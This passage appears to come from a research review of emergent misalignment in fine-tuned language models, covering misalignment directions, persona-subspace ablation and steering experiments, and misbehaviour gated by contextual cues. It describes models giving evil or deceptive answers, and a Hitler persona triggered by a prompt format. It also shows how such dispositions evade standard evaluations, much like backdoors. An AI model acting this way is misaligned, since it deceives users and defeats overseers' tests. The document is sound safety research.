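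They sampled 2,000 test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with language models, and kept 822 that a smaller model had answered harmfully when instructed to be evil. Before any bad training, they recorded the model's activation h at the last token of each prompt. They calculated each prompt's distance from the training data as 1 − cos(h, μ), where μ is the average activation over the training prompts. After the bad training, GPT-5.4 rated the evilness of each answer from 0 to 100.

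Prompts farther from the training data led to less evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across the twelve settings, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance increased. Before the bad training, the average correlation was only −0.07. Something about a prompt's position in the original model's activations therefore helps determine how strongly the training affects the answers to it.

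The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer with the best correlation in each model. Many other layers showed the same pattern. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, so open-endedness could explain part of the effect. It can't explain the results for insecure code, where it had no strong negative correlation with distance.

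Distance is also a poor predictor when a prompt changes but its meaning stays the same. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the evilness of the answers by more than 50 points, but changes in distance barely predicted these effects. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to predict evilness from the original model's activations worked better. Its correlations with the effects of random tokens and paraphrases ranged from 0.33 to 0.75, compared with −0.06 to 0.69 for the usual misalignment direction.

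*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives a possible mechanism. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted both. At layer 32 of the Qwen models, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when the researchers measured overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

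### The same content as advice and as code

Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. In the original medical data, for example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to give blood, and the assistant wrongly says that it does. In the recast version, the user asks for a program that determines eligibility. In a dataset of unpopular tastes, they turned a sentence expressing a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos into a function that returns that sentence. They also turned insecure code into bad programming advice.

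The versions in code format caused less misalignment on the standard questions, an average drop of 52.5%. Those questions are mostly ordinary conversation, so the drop fits the earlier result that misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern without code. When tutoring, models trained on misaligned tutoring misbehaved far more than models trained on misaligned critiques. Changing the prompt's topic mattered less than changing the task.

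Format also had a large effect on the directions, as this table of results from Li and colleagues shows.

| Original model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
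| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The medical direction is closer to the one for unpopular tastes than to the one for the same medical content written as code. This is surprising if the directions mainly represent harm, since liking bad music is harmless. But the similarity between the two medical directions, 0.46, is far higher than it would be for two random directions. The medical models probably share a component across formats and also have a large component that depends on the format.

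Li and colleagues also ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction at layer 32 reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

If all models shared one misalignment direction, the second ablation should have reduced misalignment too. Two perpendicular directions with separate functions would not predict this result either, because removing the code direction should have made little difference. The code direction may include something that normally restrains bad answers in the medical model. It may also affect coherence, since the measure counts only answers that are both misaligned and coherent. The experiment used only one pair of models and had no random direction as a control. Domingues and colleagues also warn that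 such rates are sensitive to the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that ablating any misalignment direction will suppress misalignment in any related model, but it provides little evidence about what the code direction does.

### Fine-tuned models and prompted evil personas

Li and colleagues also object to describing emergent misalignment as a switch to a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were prompted with either an instruction to act evil or eight examples of evil answers. They used all 2,000 prompts for this test because they had selected the subset of 822 with the help of an evil persona.

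The correlation between distance from the insecure code and evilness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for the models told to be evil, and +0.43 for those that had seen examples. The instruction made the models more evil overall than fine-tuning did, with an average score of 50 compared with 28, but their evilness did not consistently depend on distance.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, they ranged from +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B to −0.66 in Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo gave −0.65, so the instruction and the training produced nearly the same pattern in that model.

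This comparison is good evidence against a persona that fine-tuning turns on equally for every prompt, but much weaker evidence against persona features like those in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning could strengthen such a feature most on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from the training data would then predict where the model misbehaves, even though one general direction produced the misbehaviour in every case.

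### Shared heads and shared weights

Similar directions in two models could still come from different computations, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the network that produce them. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B with LoRA on medical, financial and sports advice, then examined the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. For each of 368 heads, they copied the head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction.

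Three heads, in layers 18 and 21, were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.001 heads. That baseline is too lenient, because heads just before layer 23 may have a larger effect on it after any kind of fine-tuning. The models' rankings of all the heads had correlations between 0.46 and 0.60, so they were similar but far from identical.

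Replacing each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment, as the table shows. The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

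The heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the three shared heads in one fine-tuned model with those from another, and measured the effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones. The replacement outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own. The generation and exchange experiments used only nine prompts. All the models learned from bad advice, so the study adds to the evidence that such models converge, but doesn't test the case in which Li and colleagues found no convergence.

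The weight changes may overlap in a similar way. According to Nadaf, Arturi and colleagues report in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. This means a few directions of weight change account for much of what the fine-tunes have in common.

Two models could have similar weight changes but different activation directions, or the reverse. Nadaf points to a model from Soligo and colleagues whose adapter writes along a single vector. The adapter made the model misaligned, but that vector's cosine with the misalignment direction was only 0.04. The update evidently acts on that direction largely through later computation.

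### Signatures that did not track behaviour

Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the adapter's weights changed direction sharply during training, around the time misalignment appeared. To detect such a turn at step t, researchers take the adapter's weight vector vₜ and calculate the cosine between v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ and v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse course.

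*An Emergent Mirage* applied this measure while alternately training Qwen2.5 14B on bad and good financial advice. The cosine rose sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with a change in misalignment. In later phases, the cosine did not rise sharply at the same point, and it oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradients also showed no clear spike when misalignment began.

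These results count against using a sharp turn in the weights as a warning sign. Nadaf argues that they don't bear on the convergence of activation directions, because they describe an adapter's path during training. That seems right. The study used no repeated runs or significance tests for this comparison, so its failure to find a stable signature is uncertain.

### Why the results conflict

The results differ most clearly in the format of the training data. The high cosines are between models trained on advice or ordinary conversation, and the near-zero and negative ones involve code. Part of this difference could come from the format of the models' answers, since a model trained on code may insert code where it doesn't belong. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and found code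 or references to it in 37% to 66% of their answers to non-coding questions. If the misaligned answers contain more code than the aligned ones, the direction will partly represent code. The larger Olmo model may not have this problem, but comparing directions on answers with the same format would show whether it does.

The fine-tuning method could also matter. Nadaf describes work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which LoRA training on insecure code shifted a 32-billion-parameter model toward a persona direction, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout, and their medical and financial directions still had a cosine of 0.77. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't always prevent convergence, but it might explain why the insecure-code model was an exception.

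Starting from the same model makes convergence more likely but does not guarantee it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used the same method to compute directions in fine-tunes of four small models and found that they were nearly perpendicular. Their training data was appropriate in its own context. For example, a model trained on advice to share research data then recommended sharing app users' private data. Training on choosing animals by sex raised the rate of misaligned answers about human gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, while misalignment on the standard general questions stayed at or below 2%.

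These models learned narrow misbehaviour, so one would expect their directions to be separate. But Bakman and colleagues computed each direction from questions about a different subject, which could also have lowered the cosines. Their explanation, which is close to that of Li and colleagues, is that the test questions already resembled the training questions inside the original model. Reducing this resemblance during training lowered misalignment in most settings.

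There is less evidence of a shared direction between models with different origins. Syed used linear regression to translate directions between the four small models, which came from different families. In six of the twelve pairings, subtracting the translated direction substantially reduced the number of answers containing unwanted code, but random or perpendicular directions of the same size had comparable effects. In three of the four models, the model's own direction did much better than these controls. Because the experiment measured unwanted code rather than malice, it can't rule out a shared direction for malice.

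Shared components unrelated to misalignment could also explain some high cosines. In the earlier example of two honesty directions, a shared component raised the cosine from 0 to 0.8 without changing the private components. In misaligned models, such a component might represent harm, but it might also represent a confident tone or the absence of warnings.

A few very large entries in the residual stream can distort the cosine between two directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that such entries made raw cosines vary from 0.63 to 0.99 across different splits of the same data. The study therefore rescaled each entry by its standard deviation before comparing directions. Comparing average activations without first subtracting a baseline is even riskier. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the averages for different kinds of sycophancy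 were almost identical because they mostly reflected what the situations had in common.

Subtracting the component that two directions share can make similar directions look opposed. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that the cosine between a speech model's directions for angry and happy speech fell from 0.69 to −0.56 after a component shared by four emotions was removed. But the angry direction then no longer made the model sound angry, so the shared component had contained part of the emotion. Removing everything that misaligned models have in common could likewise remove the misalignment itself. A better control is to subtract only what the misaligned models share with models trained on good answers in the same format.

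Common components don't seem to explain all the convergence among advice models, since Nadaf still found a similarity of 0.90 between three of these models after removing one such component. The strongest evidence is for a direction that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice strengthens in copies of the same model. It is unclear whether fine-tuning on insecure code also strengthens this direction, because the comparisons that found low cosine similarities also changed the data format and used full fine-tuning.

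## Adding and removing directions to test what behaviour depends on

Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice moves copies of one model in similar directions. That similarity doesn't show whether the misalignment depends on the shared direction, or whether the direction existed before training. In July 2026, Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested both points in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf found a persona subspace before any training on bad advice, then removed that same subspace from some models and added it to others.

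### Finding the subspace before training

The method keeps a text fixed and changes only the description of its author. For 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), the model wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. It then read this answer twice, once after a description of a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance and once after one of a cautious and helpful writer. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer each time and subtracted the cautious average from the reckless one. Because the answer was identical in both readings, the difference can't come from its content. But the difference may partly reflect the wording of the descriptions, and it doesn't show that the model would act on them.

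Repeating this at 24 middle layers gave 288 difference vectors per subject, and Nadaf kept the four perpendicular directions that best captured them. On the overlap measure introduced earlier, the subspaces they span for different subjects averaged 0.513, against a chance level of 0.00078. Overlap ranged from 0.479 between medicine and code to 0.545 between finance and sports. The subspace for code therefore overlaps with the others almost as much as they overlap with each other, although Li and colleagues found little convergence between models fine-tuned on advice and models fine-tuned on code.

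Since the style subspaces overlapped even more, Nadaf also checked whether the persona directions were just style directions, by combining the four subspaces of each kind into a shared core of eight dimensions and measuring how much the cores overlapped. The overlap was 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core and about 90% outside the topic core. Both overlaps are below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance. But 0.182 is more than a hundred times the chance level, so the persona core has a stylistic part, and a different set of style contrasts might capture more of it.

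The persona core also captures between 89% and 94% of each subject's subspace. The baseline for this measure is high, because eight directions fitted to four unrelated four-dimensional subspaces would capture half of them on average.

Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between three fine-tunes of this model, against 0.11 for random weight changes, and also found that training on one subject affected answers in another. Nadaf measured this effect with a margin, the log probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (natural-log units), and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11 nats. The fine-tunes resemble one another, but showing that they depend on the subspace found beforehand requires an intervention.

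### Removing the subspace and adding it

To remove the subspace, Nadaf replaced each activation h at layers 18, 24 and 30 with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at that layer. In the main experiment, Nadaf applied this edit throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice and switched it off before testing the model.

The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% across 2,100 answers from three training runs. Removing a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%. The result also held for extreme-sports advice, where the rate fell from 25.9% to 0.0%. The drop persisted after a second pass through the training data, whereas in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments misalignment gradually returned with longer training.

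Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model was much less effective. It cut the rate by about 36%, from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace didn't reduce it. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for acquiring the misalignment than for expressing it. The edit may also have been too limited, since it covered only three layers. Soligo and colleagues eliminated nearly all the misalignment in a fine-tuned model by removing a direction at every layer, though they took that direction from an already misaligned model.

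For the opposite test, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction û to the original model's activations, so that h became h + αsû, where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer. This caused misalignment without any fine-tuning. The misalignment rate rose from 0.0% at α = 0.10 to 5.6% at 0.20 and 45.4% at 0.30. At least 98% of the answers were coherent at these values of α, but fewer than 5% were at α = 0.50. Random vectors of the same length caused no misalignment.

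These results suggest that training draws on a general structure the model already has rather than creating one. When fine-tuning on financial advice could not use a subspace saved beforehand, the model did not become misaligned, and strengthening one direction from that subspace was enough to misalign the original model. If fine-tuning had built new directions for bad behaviour, the saved subspace should have mattered no more than a random one.

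Removing the direction during training gives better evidence about what training does than adding it. Adding the direction may work like instructing the model with the description used to find it, and a model told to be reckless would be expected to give reckless answers. Li and colleagues also found that models instructed to be evil often misbehave on different prompts than models fine-tuned on insecure code do.

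Nadaf also examined the first update of fine-tuning, before the model could have built anything new. The first update on insecure code raised the margin for misaligned answers slightly more than a first update on the same code presented as teaching material. The gap was about 7% of their shared effect and appeared in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. Some connection between insecure code and broad misalignment therefore exists from the start. However, the first update on harmless chat raised the margin even more, so most of the effect is unrelated to bad intent. The measurement also didn't involve the persona subspace, so it can't show that the connection depends on that subspace.

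None of this is evidence of merging, since the overlap of 0.513 comes from the model before any training on bad advice.

### Why editing the weights did not work

Nadaf first tried to prevent misalignment by blocking the part of each weight update that writes into the subspace misalignment appears to depend on. The block barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it. Allowing only that part of the update still produced a rate of 11.5%. As with the adapter from Soligo and colleagues, a weight change can evidently strengthen a direction indirectly.

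Nadaf then tried three edits to finished weights, and all of them left the disposition in place:

- **Removing a general misalignment direction.** Nadaf took a direction for being a misaligned assistant, subtracted what it shared with portraying a villain, and removed the rest from the original model's weights. This reduced the model's ability to portray bad characters at least as much as its preference for misaligned answers.
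- **Subtracting the persona part of a fine-tune.** This part was only 0.3% of the total weight change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
- **Blocking six weight matrices.** Nadaf edited the original model so that these matrices could no longer write into the subspace, then added the persona direction at increasing strengths. The preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what they captured lay inside the supposedly cleared subspace.

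The last result isn't very surprising, because other layers could still write into the subspace, and adding a direction straight to the residual stream bypasses the edited matrices. All three edits used the same method to translate the activation subspace into weights, and Nadaf judged them by log probabilities instead of generated answers. The results are good evidence against this kind of edit, but a different kind might work.

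### Limits of the study

The most serious problem is that the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The rate at which models gave the bad financial advice they had learned was 0.902 after normal training and 0.000 after training without the subspace. Nadaf had required the rate to stay within 5 points. The same alignment ratings determine both measures, so an edit that makes all answers more aligned will lower both. The result therefore doesn't show whether the edit blocked a general tendency to misbehave or stopped the model from learning to play any bad character.

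Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice may itself be part of the general disposition. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results count against this as a general rule, because their penalty left the trained bad answers almost intact. The model may also have learned the bad advice in a form that worked only while the subspace was missing. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the test conditions differed from the training conditions. Testing the same model with the removal still on would help show whether this explanation is right.

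The subspace also overlaps with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant persona (average cosine 0.565), so removing the subspace might have reduced misalignment by disrupting the assistant in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking the assistant direction out of the subspace, and misalignment still fell to 0.0%, which is good evidence against this explanation.

The random control matched the persona subspace in rank but not in how much of the activation it removed. A random four-dimensional subspace holds less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona subspace holds much more. Part of the effect could therefore come from removing something the model uses heavily for many purposes. A subspace that holds a similar share of the squared length, perhaps one for style, would be a better control.

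One of Nadaf's further claims reverses depending on the measure used. Nadaf trained a model on a fixed amount of bad data spread across four subjects and compared it with a model that combined four separately trained adapters by adding them. The log probability of misaligned answers was 12.6 nats higher in the jointly trained model, but the margin between misaligned and aligned answers was 9.2 nats lower, because joint training had also made the aligned answers more likely. The bad mixture scored higher on both measures than an equally varied mixture of harmless data.

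In generated answers, the misalignment rate was 26.9% after training on four subjects and averaged 15.4% after training on one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data across more subjects increases misalignment, but these results don't justify that conclusion.

All the results above come from one author, one model and LoRA training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides the closest independent comparison, with similar tests on Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating a model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Both results agree with Nadaf's, though the second effect is small.

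When they tried to suppress the direction during training, they got the opposite result from Nadaf's. Steering Qwen2.5-7B away from the direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 24% to 50%. In the 32B model, the rate rose from about 19% to 28%. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate in either model.

A likely explanation is that steering pushed the activations below their usual level along the direction, and fine-tuning changed the weights to compensate. That change would remain after the steering stopped. Nadaf's projection instead held the activations at zero along the subspace, however the weights changed. The studies also differed in training method, since Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights in this experiment. Whatever the explanation, a direction's effect on a finished model does not reliably predict what will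 happen if developers suppress that direction during training.

### When a successful edit misleads

An edit that reliably changes behaviour may not have changed what the researcher intended. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model on a task that asks whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that it followed, so it got every contradiction wrong. Steering near the output raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%, which appeared to fix the problem completely.

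Applying the same vector to rules that the model already handled well lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. Directly raising the score of that answer had the same effect as the vector. Steering only at the final answer restored full accuracy on the contradictions, while steering only during the preceding reasoning had no effect. The vector changed which answer the model gave without improving its logic.

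A vector that seems to increase honesty could have a similar flaw. If it only makes the model more critical, the model will report more real bugs but also report bugs in code that has none. Testing it on clean code would reveal this. The simplest version of the problem is less likely to affect Nadaf's results, because the model wrote free-form answers and no single word could make them misaligned.

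Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a model uses an edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves, writing it down after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one written state but left the text alone. If the model uses that representation, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

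Ordinary steering vectors did not seem to recreate a natural state in this way. Shih and colleagues tested one vector for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and another for translating English into Spanish in Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference in activations between prompts with correct examples of the task and prompts with scrambled examples. Steering with vectors of that typical length had little effect.

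The largest dose that left Nadaf's model coherent was 30% of the typical length of an activation, added at every token and at three layers. A useful comparison would be how far fine-tuning itself moves the activations along the same direction. If fine-tuning moves them much less, adding the direction may misalign the model for a different reason than fine-tuning does.

Large edits can also activate parts of a network that ordinary text leaves inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless, or it can make the model reach its answer through computations it would not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that editing a subspace can have the expected effect through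 a dormant pathway, even if part of that subspace normally has no influence on the output.

To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models and designed them to stay inactive on all their ordinary test prompts. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace to swap between two inputs to change the answer. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Measuring the distance between edited and natural activations did not identify these cases.

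The same problem seems rare in some unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions the model normally uses from the search. Their check is less reliable when every neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual.

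A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared swapping a learned part of an activation with swapping the whole activation. If an activation splits into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. Suppose swapping the whole changes the output by 2 and swapping one part changes it by 3. Swapping the rest must then change it by about −1, so the part has a larger effect only because it leaves out the rest, which has the opposite effect.

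In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction had three times the effect of the whole activation. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding a larger one. Nadaf's subspace avoids this bias because it was extracted without using its effect on behaviour. Still, the injected model's higher rate (45.4%, compared with 27.7% for the fine-tuned model) mostly reflects the chosen dose, so it is not extra evidence that fine-tuning works through the subspace.

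A successful edit also does not show that its direction is the only one that works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds, for five traits in two models, that many geometrically distinct vectors have the same effect on behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of training prompt and found that they produced different directions that worked about equally well. It also found that a vector with a good average effect can do nothing on some inputs or have the opposite effect. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed the same way and when the vector separated the two classes well. A vector that works on average in both medicine and code could therefore still fail on many individual inputs in either domain.

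### Probing and steering can favour different directions

Researchers often steer with a direction they found with a probe, but the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the two uses along a continuous family of directions. Each direction is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the direction is simply Δ. Smaller values of λ give more weight to components that vary little within each class.

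For example, let Δ be (1, 1), and suppose the two entries vary independently, with variances of 1 and 9. With λ = 0, the direction is (1, 1/9), because the second entry is too noisy to be much use to a probe. If the model's behaviour depends equally on both entries, steering along this direction has about 78% of the effect of steering the same distance along (1, 1).

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing steering directions that disrupted unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δ than the best probe was. The best probe had 21% to 64% of Δ's steering effect for truthfulness and about the same effect as Δ for sentiment. When directions were transferred between models, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while Δ kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. Agreement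 between probes may therefore overstate how similarly two models use a concept.

A concept can also be present in a form that steering can't easily exploit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found this for five kinds of factual concept in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The information was present but not aligned with the model's output, and steering had no effect. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a representation is absent. This might also help explain why Gilg and colleagues' preference vector predicted Qwen's choices but hardly changed them.

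### Why success in two contexts is not enough

A representation shared between contexts can still have opposite effects in each. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) gave small models facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and asked about one of the two people. The models had a direction that tracked how the two colours were related, whichever person the question concerned. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same edit along this direction shifted the output scores toward the correct person's colour by 0.00304 in one kind of prompt, and away from it by 0.00223 in another with different answer words. The effects were tiny, but their signs were statistically clear. In Llama 3.2 1B, the edit shifted the scores toward the correct person's colour in both kinds of prompt.

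Adding a small vector v to an activation changes an output by approximately g·v, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation. The gradient depends on the rest of the computation, which differs between contexts, so the same edit can have different effects. If adding an honesty direction makes the model more honest with patients but less honest in code reviews, the model could still be using the same representation in both.

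Researchers can more easily mistake two separate variables for one shared variable than the reverse. Suppose that a model's honesty with patients depends only on the first entry of an activation, and its honesty about code depends only on the second. Adding (1, 1) to the activation increases both entries, so a researcher will see more honesty in both settings even though the variables are separate.

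Ablating a direction doesn't show whether the model uses it as a single variable. If an honest medical conversation produces (1, 0), removing its component along (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5). If an honest code review produces (0, 1), the same edit leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The relevant entry falls by half in each case, so honesty weakens in both settings even though the model never uses (1, 1) as a single variable. Comparing the results with those for a random direction wouldn't help, because (1, 1) does affect both behaviours. Editing a subspace with several dimensions makes it even more likely that two variables will be mistaken for one, since the subspace can contain both in full.

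Finding a direction in one context and testing it in the other is more informative. In this example, the medical direction (1, 0) would have no effect on code reviews. The edit should also be no larger than natural differences, and the model should use the new value correctly. If a researcher copies the honesty value from a frank medical conversation into a code review, the model should report the bugs that are there and no others.

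In a similar test using Nadaf's method, a researcher could extract the persona subspace from medicine alone and remove it while fine-tuning the model on insecure code. The medical and code subspaces overlap by 0.479, so just over half of the code subspace would remain. If broad misalignment still disappeared, it would depend on the part the two subspaces share. If it persisted, the part specific to code might be enough to produce it.

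## Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts after training

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its answers to general questions that had little to do with its training data. A model can answer those well and still misbehave when a prompt resembles what it was trained on, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. A disposition that seems absent may therefore be a general one that the standard questions don't activate.

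### Three remedies for emergent misalignment

Dubiński's team tested three ways to prevent or undo emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful and harmless conversations, and inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable. If the prompt already tells the model to be malicious, training on malicious answers should do little to make it malicious in general, so the behaviour should disappear when developers remove the prompt.

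In one test of dilution, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The team then reworded three of these questions to involve fishing, seafood or the sea. None of them asked for a recipe, but the model gave misaligned answers to them 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time.

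Insecure code produced a larger gap. The table gives some of the team's results. The cue is a change that makes the prompt look more like the training data.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
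| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Making even 10% of the training data harmless chat removed almost all misalignment from GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions. This fits Evans's explanation that misalignment spreads because training on insecure code never rewards good behaviour elsewhere. Harmless chat does reward it, but only in ordinary conversation.

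The evidence is much weaker for later fine-tuning. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. That is roughly ten times the rate without a cue, but the harmless conversations still removed nearly all the cued misbehaviour. The effect of smaller amounts of later training is harder to judge. For example, OpenAI's quick realignment of GPT-4o could have left misalignment that depended on a coding cue, and the tests might have missed it because their prompts had no coding category.

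Inoculation prompting had the least predictable results. After GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, up to 31% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Some of the system prompts that brought misalignment back were harmless requests for honesty, which did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

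Another experiment used data that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time. After inoculation, it nearly always did so when the inoculation prompt was present and almost never without it, though prompts with the opposite meaning could also bring the persona back. The effect of a single prompt ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs, and with a second inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of cues triggered the persona, so these figures illustrate what can happen rather than what usually does.

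*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity to meaning with an invented word. The model often still misbehaved when prompts negated the inoculation prompt or replaced the word with English synonyms. It seems to react to the presence of the cue and largely ignore the meaning of the sentence around it.

### Two questions instead of one

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the prediction error both by shifting the model's overall tendencies and by creating tendencies tied to features of the context, such as a code template. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code shows both effects, with misaligned answers rising from 20% to 65% when the prompts resemble coding tasks. The three remedies mostly reduce the overall shift.

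The misbehaviour that follows a cue extends beyond the cue's subject. A coding cue leads to harmful advice, extreme political views and deception on subjects unrelated to code. The team therefore describes it as broad misalignment behind a "contextual gate".

Whether values are merged or separate involves two questions. One is whether a single representation produces the behaviour across many subjects (content). The other is in which contexts that representation affects what the model does (activation). In the earlier case of one honesty direction behind a gate, the content is general but the activation is context-bound.

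This removes some of the apparent conflict between the internal studies. Shared persona features are evidence about content, while Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour declines with distance from the training data is mainly evidence about activation, so the same model can show both.

However, behaviour alone can't show that there is only one representation behind the gate. Training might have created a second broad disposition that works only in cued contexts, and the model's answers would look much the same. Soligo and colleagues found distinct linear representations for broad and narrow misalignment. Dubiński's team cites this to support the view that the conditional and unconditional parts are separable, but the finding is an imperfect match because the conditional part is itself broad.

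### Chat and agentic tasks

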